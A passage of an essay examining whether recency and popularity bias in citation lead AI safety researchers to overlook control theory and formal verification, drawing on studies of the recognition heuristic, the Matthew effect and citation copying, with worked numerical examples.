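# Do recency and popularity bias lead AI safety researchers to neglect older control theory and formal verification?

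## What the claim says and what would count as neglect

AI safety research, a young field, aims to prevent harm from AI systems. Two older fields deal with similar problems. Control theory is the mathematics of keeping a changing system within desired behaviour by measuring it and feeding corrections back. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system, as modelled, satisfies a precisely stated property. Some critics say AI safety researchers overlook what these fields established decades ago. For example, Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, calls parts of control theory underutilised in work on AI. One proposed cause is a bias of attention, in which researchers read and cite what is recent and what others already cite, and so never get to the older work.

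Complaints of being overlooked are common in every field. Kochen (1987), in *How Well Do We Acknowledge Intellectual Debts?*, surveyed university faculty, and many said they had read papers that should have cited their own earlier work but did not. The critics of AI safety may still be right, but their claim needs to be stated precisely before anyone can test it.

### The three fields

Researchers disagree about what counts as AI safety. People in the field test whether chatbots will help someone build a weapon, study what happens inside neural networks, and write theory about machines more capable than people. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that the field includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including work on privacy and algorithmic bias. They also show that many researchers in practice limit the field to catastrophic risks from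 future systems. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from an April 2025 conference, covers technical work, mostly on general-purpose AI, and excludes policy.

Someone could make the alleged gap grow or shrink just by changing the definition of AI safety research. Suppose a team proves that a neural network steering an aircraft will keep its distance from other aircraft. Under the simple definition, the team does AI safety research, and its papers presumably cite a lot of work on formal verification. Under a definition that covers only general-purpose AI, the team is outside the field and its citations don't count.

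A thermostat is control theory in miniature. It measures the temperature of a room, compares the reading with the setting, adjusts the heating and measures again. Write T for the room's temperature, S for the setting and O for the temperature outside. Suppose the heating works harder the further T falls below S, and the room loses heat faster the further T rises above O:

dT/dt = g(S − T) − k(T − O)

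The left side is the rate at which the room warms. The number g measures how strongly the thermostat reacts, and k measures how leaky the room is. Setting the rate to zero gives the temperature at which the room settles, which is below the setting by a fraction k/(k + g) of the difference between S and O. If the thermostat is set to 20 degrees, it is 0 degrees outside and g is nine times k, the room settles at 18 degrees, whatever temperature it started from. Control theorists prove similar results about much harder systems, such as aircraft and chemical plants. They might prove that the system will settle, or that no disturbance below a certain size can push it past a certain limit. Each result holds only as far as the equation describes the real system, and opening a window, for example, changes k.

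Formal verification means proving that a system meets a specification, which is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. For example, a program that computes an average by dividing a total by a count can work on a thousand test lists and still fail on an empty one, whose count is zero. If the programmer adds a check so that the division runs only when the count is not zero, a short proof covers every possible list, because the count has always passed the check before the computer divides. The specification here is "This program never divides by zero." The proof does not show that the average is correct, because the specification covers only division by zero.

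Engineers apply the same idea to physical machines and use software to check the proofs. *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) lists quadcopters, the European Train Control System and aircraft collision-avoidance protocols among the subjects of such proofs. These proofs, too, are about a model of the machine.

In current usage, "AI control" means the oversight of AI models that may be untrustworthy, which is different from control theory. The two are easy to confuse. Song and colleagues start from the engineering definition of control, which includes a feedback loop, but then apply the term to off-switches, the monitoring of users and the containment of systems that may try to undermine their overseers. A search for "control" in AI safety papers will therefore return many that use none of the mathematics of feedback control.

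### Four conditions

To say that attention bias makes AI safety researchers neglect older work is to make a causal claim. It is true of a particular older result only if all of the following hold:

1. The result bears on a current problem in AI safety.
2. AI safety researchers do not use it.
3. Attention bias is the reason they do not.
4. Without the bias they would have used it, and their work would have gained by it.

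Neglect here means failing to use an older result that bears on a current problem and would have helped. Neglect and bias can each occur without the other. If a useful theorem is in a journal whose notation AI researchers cannot follow, they would miss it even if they had no preference for recent or popular work. If a researcher passes over a paper from the 1970s because hardly anyone cites it, bias has affected her choice. But this is not neglect if the paper's method can handle only a dozen variables and her neural network has billions, because the method would not have helped her.

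*Citation accuracy, citation noise, and citation bias* (Bornmann and Leibel, 2025) adopts a definition of bias as "a direct causal effect that is unjustified". If old papers get few citations in AI safety, their age may not be the cause, since old papers also tend to be about other things. A preference for new papers can also be justified. Someone who studies how language models deceive their users will find little relevant work from 1975. Relying a little on popularity is sensible too, because citation counts carry some information about quality. These preferences become biases when they are stronger than the usefulness of the work justifies.

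Bornmann and Leibel also separate bias from noise, by which they mean random variation in what authors choose to cite. If AI safety researchers miss papers at random, new and old alike, some good old results will go unused even without a preference for recent or popular work.

The condition about what researchers would have done without the bias is the hardest to check. Nobody can observe this, so any evidence has to be indirect.

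### Absences that are not neglect

The easiest evidence to find is a missing citation, when a paper does not cite an older result that seems relevant to its problem. Several things other than neglect also lead to missing citations.

Sometimes researchers know the older work and have good reason to leave it aside, which is justified non-use rather than neglect. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which did much to set the field's early technical agenda, Amodei and colleagues praised the formal verification of the American aircraft collision avoidance system as impressive and successful. They added that such work had not focused much on modern machine learning systems, for which formal verification is often not feasible. In 2025, Song and colleagues similarly held that formal verification gives a complete guarantee under stated assumptions, but that the methods then available could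 not support strong assurances about the behaviour of the most advanced AI models.

Difficulties with the model itself don't justify ignoring the other targets for proof that Song and colleagues list, including code written by AI and the measures that contain an AI system. A justification like this one can also go out of date. *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* acknowledged in 2020 that the usual assumptions of verification tools break down for real autonomous systems, but still called pessimism premature.

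Researchers can also use an old result through a later textbook or survey. The reference list of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* includes Başar and Bernhard's book on H-infinity control, a branch of control theory for designing systems to handle the worst disturbance they may meet, and Basseville's 1988 survey of methods for detecting changes in signals. Anyone who counted only references to the original papers would miss both. This is common. Meng, Varol and Barabási (2023), in *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science*, looked at papers that mention a well-known discovery in physics without citing the work that introduced it. For three of the four topics they examined most closely, around 60% of those papers cited something else that cited the original.

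Researchers may also have an older result without citing it, because they rediscovered it independently. Leibniz published the calculus in 1684 without citing Newton, who had worked it out earlier but kept it largely to himself. Rediscovering a result that is already in print wastes time, but that is a smaller loss than never having it.

Finally, an idea can become such common knowledge that people stop citing its source, which the sociologist Robert K. Merton called "obliteration by incorporation". Papers on general relativity, for example, rarely cite Einstein's 1915 article. Calhoun (2010), in *Robert K. Merton*, points out that much of Merton's own work also passed into everyday sociology without his name.

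Meng and colleagues found a way to measure the effect. Their software used the sentences in which papers cite a given work to learn phrases that almost always refer to one discovery. It then searched the full text of papers for those phrases and counted a "hidden citation" whenever a paper used one without citing the original work. Across 343 topics in physics, the founding papers had on average about one hidden citation for every explicit one, though Meng and colleagues call their figures for individual papers provisional. They found the same pattern in computer science, where "Kalman" was one of the topics with many hidden citations. The Kalman filter, a 1960 method for refining an estimate as new measurements come in, is among the best-known products of control theory. An AI paper may well rely on it without citing any control theorist.

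Among papers that mention a discovery, the share that cite the original paper fell by about 20% over the 20 years after its publication, while the share that cite it either directly or through another paper rose. Counting references to original papers therefore understates the use of old results more than the use of new ones, and so favours a finding of neglect whether or not there is any.

Still, obliteration by incorporation does not explain every forgotten result. The method of Meng and colleagues detects discoveries that are already well known and have a distinctive name, and a theorem that nobody remembers has not been incorporated into anything. Anyone who claims that AI safety has absorbed an older idea should be able to point to it in the papers. That usually means looking beyond titles and abstracts, since by one estimate roughly 90% of obliteration happens in the main text. In *Assessing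 Obliteration by Incorporation* (2012), McCain set out to compare the evidence in database records with the evidence in full texts, using 1,040 articles that contain some form of the phrase "evolutionarily stable strategies", an idea from a few publications by the biologist John Maynard Smith.

### What a citation records

The references a paper does include also need interpreting. An author may cite a work to credit a method or finding they built on, to give background, to criticize it, or mostly out of courtesy because everyone in the area mentions it.

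Citations acknowledge intellectual debts less often than one might expect. *Status drives how we cite* (2020) reports a survey of 9,380 authors from many fields about 17,154 citations they had made. The respondents said that 54% of the cited works had influenced them little or not at all. Bornmann and Leibel report, from earlier reviews, that up to half of citations are perfunctory and up to 40% serve mainly to persuade. The studies behind these shares sorted citations in different ways, so the shares cannot simply be added up. Most studies of citation errors also find that between 10% and 20% of citations are wrong in some way, for instance because the cited work does not support the sentence that cites it.

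Papers rarely criticise the work they cite. Catalini, Lacetera and Oettl (2015), in *The incidence and role of negative citations in science*, had immunologists label 15,000 citations from one immunology journal, then trained software on those labels to classify the rest. About 2.4% of the 762,355 citations were negative. A small manual check of mathematics papers found 1.7%. The criticised papers were also more prominent than the others, so an old result that nobody criticises may be sound or may be little noticed.

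Citation counts still have some value. Bornmann and Daniel (2008), in *What do citation counts measure?*, reviewed the research on why authors cite. They thought much of it unreliable, but saw evidence that the motives aren't random enough to make citations useless as a measure of impact. Over many papers, counts give a rough picture of where a field's attention goes, though they are much weaker evidence of what the field uses.

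They are weaker still as evidence of what a field ought to have used. Bornmann and Leibel illustrate their idea of accuracy with an invented world of ten citing papers and five cited ones. One of the five deserved five citations and received one; another deserved two and received five. Making such a table for real papers would require knowing which papers drew on which, and reference lists do not contain that information. Even a complete table would not show neglect, because on Bornmann and Leibel's definition a citation is due when knowledge has passed from one paper into another. A researcher who has never heard of a useful theorem from 1965 has taken nothing from it, so a reference list that omits the theorem is accurate. If attention bias caused the neglect, it did so earlier, when the researcher was deciding what to read.

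## The recognition heuristic and whether it describes choosing what to read

The recognition heuristic is a precise psychological model of how people judge between something they have heard of and something they have not. It could explain why a researcher would open a familiar paper about AI and pass over an unfamiliar one about control theory. But the psychologists who proposed it tested it mostly on cities, and papers differ from cities in several relevant ways.

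### The rule and the city experiments

Goldstein and Gigerenzer (2002), in *Models of Ecological Rationality*, described the recognition heuristic, a simple rule for quickly judging which of two objects ranks higher, such as which of two cities has more people. If a person recognises only one of the cities, she infers that it has more people. Recognising a city here means only having come across its name before. Nothing else she knows about the city can change her choice.

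The rule works when names become known for reasons connected with the ranking. Newspapers mention big cities more often than small ones, so readers are more likely to have heard of the big ones. Goldstein and Gigerenzer counted the *Chicago Tribune* articles that mentioned each German city of more than 100,000 people, and asked 67 Chicago residents which of the cities they had heard of. The correlation between a city's population and its coverage was 0.70, where 1 would be a perfect match. Recognition correlated more strongly with coverage (0.79) than with population (0.60). Essen and Dortmund, for example, are large cities that got little coverage, and recognition of them was low.

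In the main experiment, 22 students at the University of Chicago compared pairs of German cities. Some judged every pair from the 25 largest cities (300 questions), and the others judged every pair from the 30 largest (435 questions). The students also marked the cities they had heard of. When they had heard of only one city in a pair, they chose it 90% of the time on average, with individual students ranging from 73% to 100%.

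A second experiment tested whether contrary information would change people's choices. Another 21 students learned that nine of the 30 largest German cities have a football team in the top league, and that these nine are larger than the others in 78% of pairs. They also learned that certain well-known cities have no team, which gave them a reason to choose an unfamiliar city that might have one instead. They still picked the familiar city in 273 of 296 such choices (92%). Goldstein and Gigerenzer had described overlapping studies in an earlier book chapter, so the two publications count as one body of evidence.

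### How often the rule gives the right answer

Two numbers determine how well the rule performs. The recognition validity, α (alpha), is the share of pairs in which the recognised object ranks higher when a person recognises only one. The knowledge validity, β (beta), is the share she gets right using other knowledge when she recognises both. Goldstein and Gigerenzer asked 20 residents of Berlin about ten topics and found that average α ranged from 0.64 for the largest seas to 0.95 for the largest Indian cities.

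Suppose there are N objects and the person recognises n of them. The objects form N(N − 1)/2 pairs. She recognises exactly one object in n(N − n) of these pairs, both in n(n − 1)/2, and neither in (N − n)(N − n − 1)/2. In the last group she can only guess, and is right half the time. Dividing each count by the total and multiplying by the chance of a right answer gives her expected accuracy:

accuracy = α × 2n(N − n)/[N(N − 1)] + β × n(n − 1)/[N(N − 1)] + ½ × (N − n)(N − n − 1)/[N(N − 1)]

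Goldstein and Gigerenzer illustrate this with three sisters who take a test on the 100 largest German cities. The youngest has heard of none, guesses every time and scores 50%. The eldest has heard of all 100, so she can never use the rule. Her β is 0.6, so she scores 60%. The middle sister has heard of 50 and has an α of 0.8 and the same β as the eldest. She scores almost 68%, the best of the three, because in about half the pairs she can use recognition, which is more reliable than her knowledge. They call this a less-is-more effect. If α and β stay the same however many objects a person recognises, the effect appears whenever α is larger than β.

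The less-is-more effect is harder to find in real people. When 52 Chicago students took tests on both American and German cities, they scored 71.1% on the American ones and 71.4% on the German ones, about which they knew far less. In another study, 16 Munich residents answered questions about American cities in four sessions about a week apart. Names they had not known at first became familiar through repetition alone, and their accuracy on questions repeated from the first session fell from 74.8% to 71.3%. Pohl (2011), in *On the use of recognition in inferential decision making*, reviewed this and later work and judged the evidence for the effect scarce and the reported effects mostly small. He noted that Goldstein and Gigerenzer gave no statistical test for the 0.3-point difference between the Chicago students' scores.

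Low values of α matter most for the claim about AI safety. Suppose the cities are replaced with 100 papers, and the question is which of two papers would help more with a certain problem. A researcher recognises 50 of the papers, mostly from her own field, but most of the useful ones come from another field. Her α might then be 0.4, a value chosen only for illustration.

| Papers she recognises in the pair | Number of pairs | Expected right answers if α = 0.8 | Expected right answers if α = 0.4 |
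|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2,500 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Both | 1,225 | 735 | 735 |
| Neither | 1,225 | 612.5 | 612.5 |
| All pairs | 4,950 | 3,347.5 (68%) | 2,347.5 (47%) |

Her score of 47% is worse than the 50% she would expect from tossing a coin for every pair. If she guessed whenever she knew only one of the two papers, she would score 52%, and if she always chose the one she had *not* heard of, she would score 58%. The less-is-more effect has also disappeared, since a colleague who knew all 100 papers would still score 60%.

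### Do people really use it?

Most people who have heard of Berlin also know that it is big. A student who picks Berlin over a city she has never heard of may therefore be using that knowledge rather than recognition alone. To separate the two, Oppenheimer (2003), in *Not so fast! (and not so frugal!)*, asked 50 people at Stanford University to compare the sizes of invented cities, such as Heingjing, and nearby towns they knew were small, such as Sausalito. They judged the real town to be larger in only 37% of the trials that counted. In a second experiment, 172 students compared invented cities with places famous for something other than their size, such as Chernobyl and Timbuktu. They chose the famous place as larger only slightly more than 40% of the time.

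Gigerenzer and Goldstein (2011), in *The recognition heuristic*, replied that these experiments fell outside the conditions for which they had proposed the rule. They listed three conditions:

- Recognition must be a good guide to the ranking.
- People must be working from memory, without a table of facts in front of them.
- They must have come to recognise the names in ordinary life, not in the laboratory.

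Invented cities have no populations, so nobody can calculate α for a test that includes them. And someone who already knows that a town is tiny doesn't need a heuristic. On this view, people use recognition only after checking that it is a sensible guide.

Pohl was not fully persuaded. He pointed out that the 2002 paper had predicted that people would choose a recognised object even if they recognised it for being small, which is close to what Oppenheimer tested. He also argued that the rule is no longer much of a shortcut if people must first search their memory for reasons not to use it.

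The critics' other main objection is that counting how often people choose the familiar city overstates how often they rely on recognition alone, because their other knowledge would usually lead them to the same choice. *Precise models deserve precise measures* (Hilbig, 2010) describes a statistical model that Hilbig, Erdfelder and Pohl built to separate reliance on recognition alone from the use of other knowledge. The model relies on the fact that a person who uses only recognition cannot tell when the familiar city is the smaller one, so she will choose it equally often whether it is smaller or larger. Someone who also uses other knowledge will choose it more often when it is larger.

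Let r be the probability that a person uses recognition alone, and let β be the probability that her knowledge is right when she uses it instead. She chooses the familiar city with probability r + (1 − r)β when it is larger, and with probability r + (1 − r)(1 − β) when it is smaller. The difference between these probabilities is (1 − r)(2β − 1). Researchers can estimate β from the pairs in which she knows both cities, then work out r from the difference.

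Hilbig gives 0.75 and 0.65 as typical values of α and β. With these values, a person who relies on recognition alone in 40% of her choices (r = 0.4) chooses the familiar city 79% of the time when it is larger and 61% of the time when it is smaller, so about 75% of her choices agree with the heuristic. Hilbig found a similar gap in real data, where 71% of choices agreed with the heuristic but the model estimated r at 0.40. In simulations, where the true rate of use was known, counting the choices that agreed with the heuristic overstated its use by about 30 percentage points on average, while the model's average error was between 2 and 8 points. The real data came from an experiment that also gave people facts about the unfamiliar cities, a condition that Gigerenzer and Goldstein regard as outside the heuristic's domain.

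Gigerenzer and Goldstein also replied that averages hide differences between people. In one experiment by Richter and Späth, German participants learned that certain familiar American cities had no international airport, a strong sign that a city is small. On average they still chose the familiar city 82% of the time, compared with 95% when they had no information about airports. Richter and Späth took the drop as evidence against the heuristic. When the pair examined the individual records, however, they found that most participants had chosen the familiar city at least 97% of the time, while the rest seemed to guess or follow some other strategy. Gigerenzer and Goldstein also complained that critics rarely specified a rival model. In the one study they knew of that had tested such models, none of the five rivals predicted people's choices better than the heuristic did.

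Later work supports a modest version of the heuristic. *The Simple Life* reports an experiment in which people's choices reflected recognition itself and not other cues. *On the role of recognition in consumer choice* describes a consensus that the heuristic accounts for some people's behaviour in some circumstances, especially when the task makes them want to save mental effort.

### Availability and fluency

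The recognition heuristic is easy to confuse with the availability and fluency heuristics. A person using the availability heuristic judges by how easily examples come to mind, or how many do. A person using the fluency heuristic recognises both objects and picks the one she recognised faster. In both cases, people compare things already in memory, while the recognition heuristic relies on the difference between what is in memory and what is not. Pohl cites an estimate that people very rarely use fluency on its own.

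Someone who writes an introduction from memory and cites the first papers that come to mind is using something closer to the availability heuristic. The recognition heuristic would apply only if she also had an unfamiliar paper in front of her.

### Where the comparison with papers breaks down

The students in the main city experiment had to judge from memory, a condition Gigerenzer and Goldstein insist on for the recognition heuristic. A researcher choosing between two papers doesn't have to rely on memory, because she can open both and read each abstract in a minute. Oppenheimer's results also suggest that people stop following recognition once they know something more relevant.

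Unlike a city's population, a paper's usefulness also depends on the reader's problem. A theorem about feedback might help someone designing a system to monitor an AI model but not someone studying how neural networks store facts. There is therefore no single ranking of papers by usefulness, and so no single α. Even for cities, as Pohl points out, α depends on which cities and people the experimenter selects. A researcher's α may be high for problems that her own field has worked on for years, because colleagues talk about the good papers, and low for a problem that another field has already solved.

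People rely less on recognition when it is a poor guide. Swiss cities that people recognise tend to be large (α was 0.86 in one study), but are barely more likely than others to be far from the centre of the country (0.51). Gigerenzer and Goldstein report that participants' answers agreed with the heuristic 89% of the time on questions about population, but only 54% of the time on questions about distance. *The Simple Life* also reports that people changed how they used recognition after learning, from a small sample, how reliable it was. But a researcher who skips an unfamiliar paper does not find out what was in it, so she could go on using recognition in an area where it misleads her.

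A citation puts a paper's title in front of new readers, some of whom will cite it in turn, whereas a city does not grow because people have heard of it. Exposure alone can influence judgement. In the last session of the Munich study, participants compared cities whose names they had learned only from the earlier sessions with cities that were new to them, and they chose the names they had seen before 74% of the time. If papers become familiar in the same way, recognition partly reflects what earlier authors happened to cite, and it is only as good a guide as their choices were.

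The most serious problem for the claim about AI safety is that the heuristic describes a choice between two things in front of the person. A researcher who never comes across a paper on control theory does not choose a familiar paper over it. The paper may be in a journal she does not read, or use terms she would not think to search for. In that case, the separation between the fields explains why she has not read it.

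She also does not have to choose between the two papers, since a reference list has room for both. Her reading time is more limited, so the heuristic is more likely to describe what she reads than what she cites.

### Choosing from a list

The comparison works best when a researcher has too many papers to look at. A search may return several hundred titles, and she will open perhaps ten. She knows little about most of them and wants to save effort, and people seem most inclined to rely on recognition under those conditions. Gigerenzer and Goldstein suggest that people can use recognition to cut a large set of options down to a short list for closer inspection, as shoppers do with brands. A researcher might do the same by opening the papers whose titles or authors she knows. If an old paper on control theory turned up in her search, this habit would count against it.

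Familiarity may also affect how people judge what they do inspect. Gigerenzer and Goldstein describe an experiment in which most people preferred a high-quality peanut butter in a blind tasting. When it came in a jar with an unknown brand, people chose it only 20% of the time, while 73% chose a worse peanut butter in a jar with a familiar brand.

Something similar happens when readers can see how often a paper has been cited. In an experiment within the survey in *Status drives how we cite*, authors rated papers they had cited, and a randomly chosen group of these authors saw each paper's citation count first. For papers in the less-cited half of their field and year, seeing the count lowered authors' ratings of overall quality, significance, generalisability and novelty. The published version of the study, *How status of research papers affects the way they are read*, adds that people read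 papers more superficially when they think less of them.

This is evidence that popularity affects judgement, but not that people use the recognition heuristic, because the authors already knew the papers and were using citation counts shown on a screen. They were also not choosing what to read, since they had cited these papers years before. The experiment did not test whether they lowered their ratings more than the counts justified.

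The same survey asked authors how they had found the papers they cited. They had found about 58% before the project began or in its early stages, when they relied more on colleagues and talks than they did later. Database searches accounted for a growing share as the work went on. Authors tended to find highly cited papers earlier and more often through other people. The researchers wrote in Social Science Space that authors had found most of the papers in the sample through database searches, which commonly display citation counts. Colleagues are therefore unlikely to mention a little-known result from another field, and if a search turns it up late in the project, the researcher has probably already chosen her methods.

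The clearest evidence about choosing from a list comes from economics. The US National Bureau of Economic Research emails a list of its new working papers to more than 23,000 subscribers every Monday. *It's Good to Be First* (Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues, 2017) studied these lists, which averaged about 20 papers. The order depended on when staff finished processing each paper, so it was effectively unrelated to quality. The paper at the top got about 33% more views, 29% more downloads and 27% more citations than other papers in the same email. Views and downloads also declined further down the list, although the last paper got a small boost. Feenberg and colleagues thought the most likely explanation was that busy readers skim the first few items.

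The experiment shows that a difference in attention unrelated to merit can change what researchers cite. It cannot show a preference for recent work, because all the papers were new, and it did not compare familiar papers with unfamiliar ones. But a paper's position in a list could put older work at a disadvantage. If a search engine lists highly cited papers first, a rarely cited theorem from 1965 will be far down the page, and a reader who looks only at the top will miss it even if she has no bias against old or obscure papers.

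## How citations gather on works already cited

When a search engine ranks papers by citations, the papers at the top tend to collect more citations and stay there. Sociologists call this feedback the Matthew effect. It could keep a useful but little-known result obscure for decades. But it also favours old papers that are already famous, so it doesn't easily explain why researchers would neglect a whole field's classics.

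### Merton's argument and Price's model

Merton's *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968) draws on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, who repeatedly said that famous scientists get too much credit and unknown ones too little for similar work. This happened mostly with joint papers, where readers remember the name they know, and when several people made the same discovery independently. One physicist said that others got credit for his ideas when he was young, and he suspected that he now got credit for other people's ideas.

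Merton also asked how the effect changes what scientists read. He cited findings that any one chemist read only about 0.5% of the articles in chemistry journals, and that 15% to 23% of psychologists' choices of articles depended on who had written them. An author's reputation is a sensible guide to what to read, since people who have done important work often do more of it. Readers who expect a paper to matter also read it more carefully and get more out of it. Merton therefore thought the effect could help science by getting new work noticed quickly, even though it was unfair to individuals. But he also gave examples of important papers by little-known authors that went unappreciated for years, including Mendel's work on heredity. He added that almost nothing was known about how often editors and referees judged papers by their authors' reputations.

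The historian of science Derek de Solla Price took Merton's idea, which was about people, and applied it to papers in mathematical form. In the model in *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* (1976), a paper with k citations receives the next one with a probability proportional to k + 1. The extra 1 stands for the paper's own publication, and without it an uncited paper could never get its first citation. Suppose a field has three papers with 0, 4 and 14 citations. Their weights are 1, 5 and 15, so their chances of getting the next citation are about 5%, 24% and 71%.

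Price showed with a simple game how unequal the results can become. An urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. A player draws a ball at random. If it is red, that counts as a success, and the player puts it back with another red ball. If it is black, the game ends. After n successes the urn holds n + 1 red balls and one black ball, so the chance of another success is (n + 1)/(n + 2). The chance of reaching at least n successes is therefore

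1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1)

With 1,000 urns, about 500 will have no successes, 100 will have at least nine, ten will have at least 99, and one will have at least 999. The urns started out identical, so all the inequality comes from luck and feedback.

The model predicts that the number of papers with n citations falls off roughly as a power of n. Price found this pattern in real citation indexes. In the 1967 index, about 73% of cited papers had only one citation, and a few had a great many.

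Price departed from the biblical verse, in which those who have little lose even that. In his model, a paper loses no weight when it goes uncited, so an obscure theorem keeps the weight it had in its first year. Its share of the total still shrinks as other papers gain citations and new ones appear.

### Copied references

Price did not explain why a paper's chance of a new citation should grow in proportion to the citations it already has. High counts might impress authors, but a simpler possibility is that authors copy references from one another.

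Simkin and Roychowdhury, in *Stochastic modeling of citation slips* (2005), looked for copying by studying misprints. Authors sometimes get the volume, page or year of a reference wrong, and if many make exactly the same mistake, most probably copied it. Simkin and Roychowdhury collected the misprints in citations to 12 famous papers, mostly in physics. One of these, a 1973 paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless, had 4,301 citations, of which 196 contained a misprint. Those 196 citations contained only 45 different misprints, one of which appeared 78 times.

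They first assumed that the 45 authors who introduced a new misprint had worked from the original paper and that the other 151 had copied the citation, which gave an estimate that 23% consulted the original. Across the 12 papers, the figure ranged from 12% to 58%. They then built a model in which copiers can also make new mistakes, and concluded that authors copy about 70% to 90% of citations from other papers' reference lists.

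They tested several objections. Some repeated misprints came from the same author citing the paper again, but allowing for this raised the 23% only to about 29%. Some misprints are easier to make than others, but even a mistake that accounted for one in 50 misprints would have turned up about four times among the 196 by chance, not 78 times. The citation database had also introduced errors, since 16 of the 88 supposed misprints they checked were correct in the original articles.

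The estimate has other limits that are harder to remove. Fewer than 5% of the citations to the Kosterlitz and Thouless paper had a misprint, and the estimate assumes that researchers who cited it without one behaved the same way. Only famous papers have enough misprints to study, and Simkin and Roychowdhury's model implies less copying for obscure papers, with about four readers for a paper with ten citations. Someone who has read a paper carefully may also copy its page numbers from another reference list to save time. Simkin and Roychowdhury thought it natural to assume that copiers had not read the paper, but accepted that they could not prove it.

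Copying would produce Price's rule even if nobody looked at citation counts. A paper in 100 reference lists has 100 times as many chances to be copied as a paper in one. Simkin and Roychowdhury modeled an author who picks three papers at random, cites them and copies a quarter of their references. The model closely reproduced the real distribution of citations.

Copying references can also keep out work from other fields. If an author builds her reference list by copying from recent AI safety papers, it will leave out any control-theory paper they don't cite, even one that is famous among engineers.

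### Telling popularity from quality

A few papers receive a large share of all citations, but they may simply be better. *The Matthew effect in empirical data* (Perc, 2014) reviews the evidence from citations and many other areas. The absence of a long tail of very high citation counts would be evidence against the Matthew effect, but finding such a tail does not establish the effect, because many other processes can produce one.

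Researchers can do better by following papers over time and checking whether those with more citations also gain new ones faster, but quality could still explain that pattern. Suppose useful papers get ten citations a year, ordinary ones get one, and nobody knows how many citations any paper has. After five years, each useful paper has 50 citations and each ordinary one has five. In the sixth year they gain ten and one, so new citations are exactly proportional to old ones even though popularity caused none of them.

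To isolate the effect, researchers need an event that changes a paper's status but not its quality. Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012), in *Matthew*, used appointments by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a major American funder of biomedical research. Appointment is a great honour, but it also brings a large research budget that could improve a scientist's later papers, so the study included only papers published before the appointment.

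They compared 424 scientists whom the institute appointed between 1984 and 2003 with 2,375 scientists who had won prizes early in their careers. They tried to match each paper by a future appointee with a paper from the comparison group that had appeared in the same journal and year, had a similar number of authors, and had nearly the same citation history up to the appointment. They found a match for 3,636 of 7,469 papers.

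Overall, the appointment had only a small effect on citations to these earlier papers. Plots by Azoulay and colleagues showed no clear gain for papers published two or more years before it, although a regression suggested some gain for certain older papers, notably those from five years before. Papers from the year just before the appointment gained most. Over the next ten years, they received about 24 more citations than the control papers, which averaged 68. The gain was about twice as large for papers in less prestigious journals. It was also larger for papers on newer topics and for those that drew on unrelated fields, where readers may find quality harder to judge.

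A less careful comparison gives a larger figure. Azoulay and colleagues first compared papers written after the appointment, matching only the scientists and a few basic features of the papers, and found that the appointees' papers had about 12% more citations. The difference shrank by more than a third when they required both papers in a pair to come from the same journal.

This is good evidence that, at least in the life sciences, status can bring a paper more citations than work of the same quality would otherwise get. But the study concerns the status of authors, and the benefit went mainly to papers so new that readers had not yet formed an opinion of them. Engineers formed their opinion of the main theorems of control theory long ago. An AI safety researcher meeting one for the first time has no such opinion and might rely on status as much as a biologist does with a new paper, though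 the study did not test this.

*Status drives how we cite* surveyed authors about how much the works they cited had influenced them, and compared their answers with those works' citation counts. The estimated chance of a major influence, such as on the choice of theory or method, was 6.2% for a work with one citation, 15.6% for one with 1,000 and 20.6% for one with 10,000. These estimates compare works cited by the same author, so the increase is not due to some authors rating influence more generously than others. Respondents also knew the contents of highly cited works better. However, highly cited works may simply be better, which would produce the same pattern, so these figures do not show that popularity was the cause.

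The experiment in the same survey comes closer to showing cause. Seeing citation counts lowered authors' ratings of less-cited papers but had no substantial effect on their ratings of papers in the more-cited half. Authors saw each paper's total citations and its rank among papers from the same field and year. A classic of control theory would have had a high total and a high rank, so seeing them would not have lowered its ratings. The survey doesn't show how readers treat very old work, because its main sample consisted of papers from 2000, 2005 and 2010. Only about 15% of the 63,049 authors invited finished the survey.

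### Adding age

If Price's rule were the whole story, the oldest papers would usually be far ahead, since they have had the most time to collect citations. In practice, citations to most papers peak within a few years and then decline. Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, proposed a model with three factors:

chance of a new citation ∝ fitness × citations so far × ageing term

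Fitness is a fixed number for each paper that measures how strongly other researchers respond to it. It is not meant to measure the paper's intrinsic value. The ageing term follows a log-normal curve, which rises to a peak and then falls, slowly at the end. Each paper has its own values for how soon citations arrive and how quickly they fade.

In the model, citations bring more citations, so modest differences in fitness become large differences in citation counts. A paper's lifetime total is 30(e^λ − 1), where λ is its fitness relative to other papers and 30 is the average reference list length they chose. A λ of 1 gives about 52 citations, and a λ of 2 gives about 192. They calculated that the feedback matters only for papers that will eventually collect more than about eight citations. Below that level, a model without feedback fits equally well.

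They tested the model on papers published in the *Physical Review* journals in the 1960s. From each paper's first five years of citations, they predicted a range for its total 25 years later, and 93.5% of the papers fell within their range. Wang, Mei and Hicks (2014) repeated the analysis in *Comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"* and got enormous errors for about 15% of papers. They found that a paper's early citations alone predicted its later ones better than the model did. *Response to comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"* (2014), by the model's creators, attributed the errors to overfitting, in which a model follows the quirks of a small amount of data too closely, and said that standard methods prevent it. The broad pattern of rise and decline does not depend on this dispute about prediction.

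Wang, Song and Barabási attribute the decline in the ageing term to a paper's novelty fading as later work absorbs its ideas. Readers who prefer new papers for no good reason would produce a similar curve, so the term does not measure recency bias.

### A famous old paper and an obscure one

An invented example shows how popularity and age combine. Suppose all papers have the same fitness, and a paper's weight halves every five years:

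weight = (k + 1) × 2^(−age/5)

A ten-year-old AI safety paper might have 99 citations, all from AI safety research. A forty-year-old control paper might have 3,999 citations but an in-field citation count of 1, because only one comes from AI safety research.

| Paper | Count that readers respond to | Calculation | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety paper, 10 years old | 99 | 100 × 1/4 | 25 |
| Control paper, 40 years old | 1 (in-field) | 2 × 1/256 | 0.008 |
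| Control paper, 40 years old | 3,999 (total) | 4,000 × 1/256 | 15.6 |

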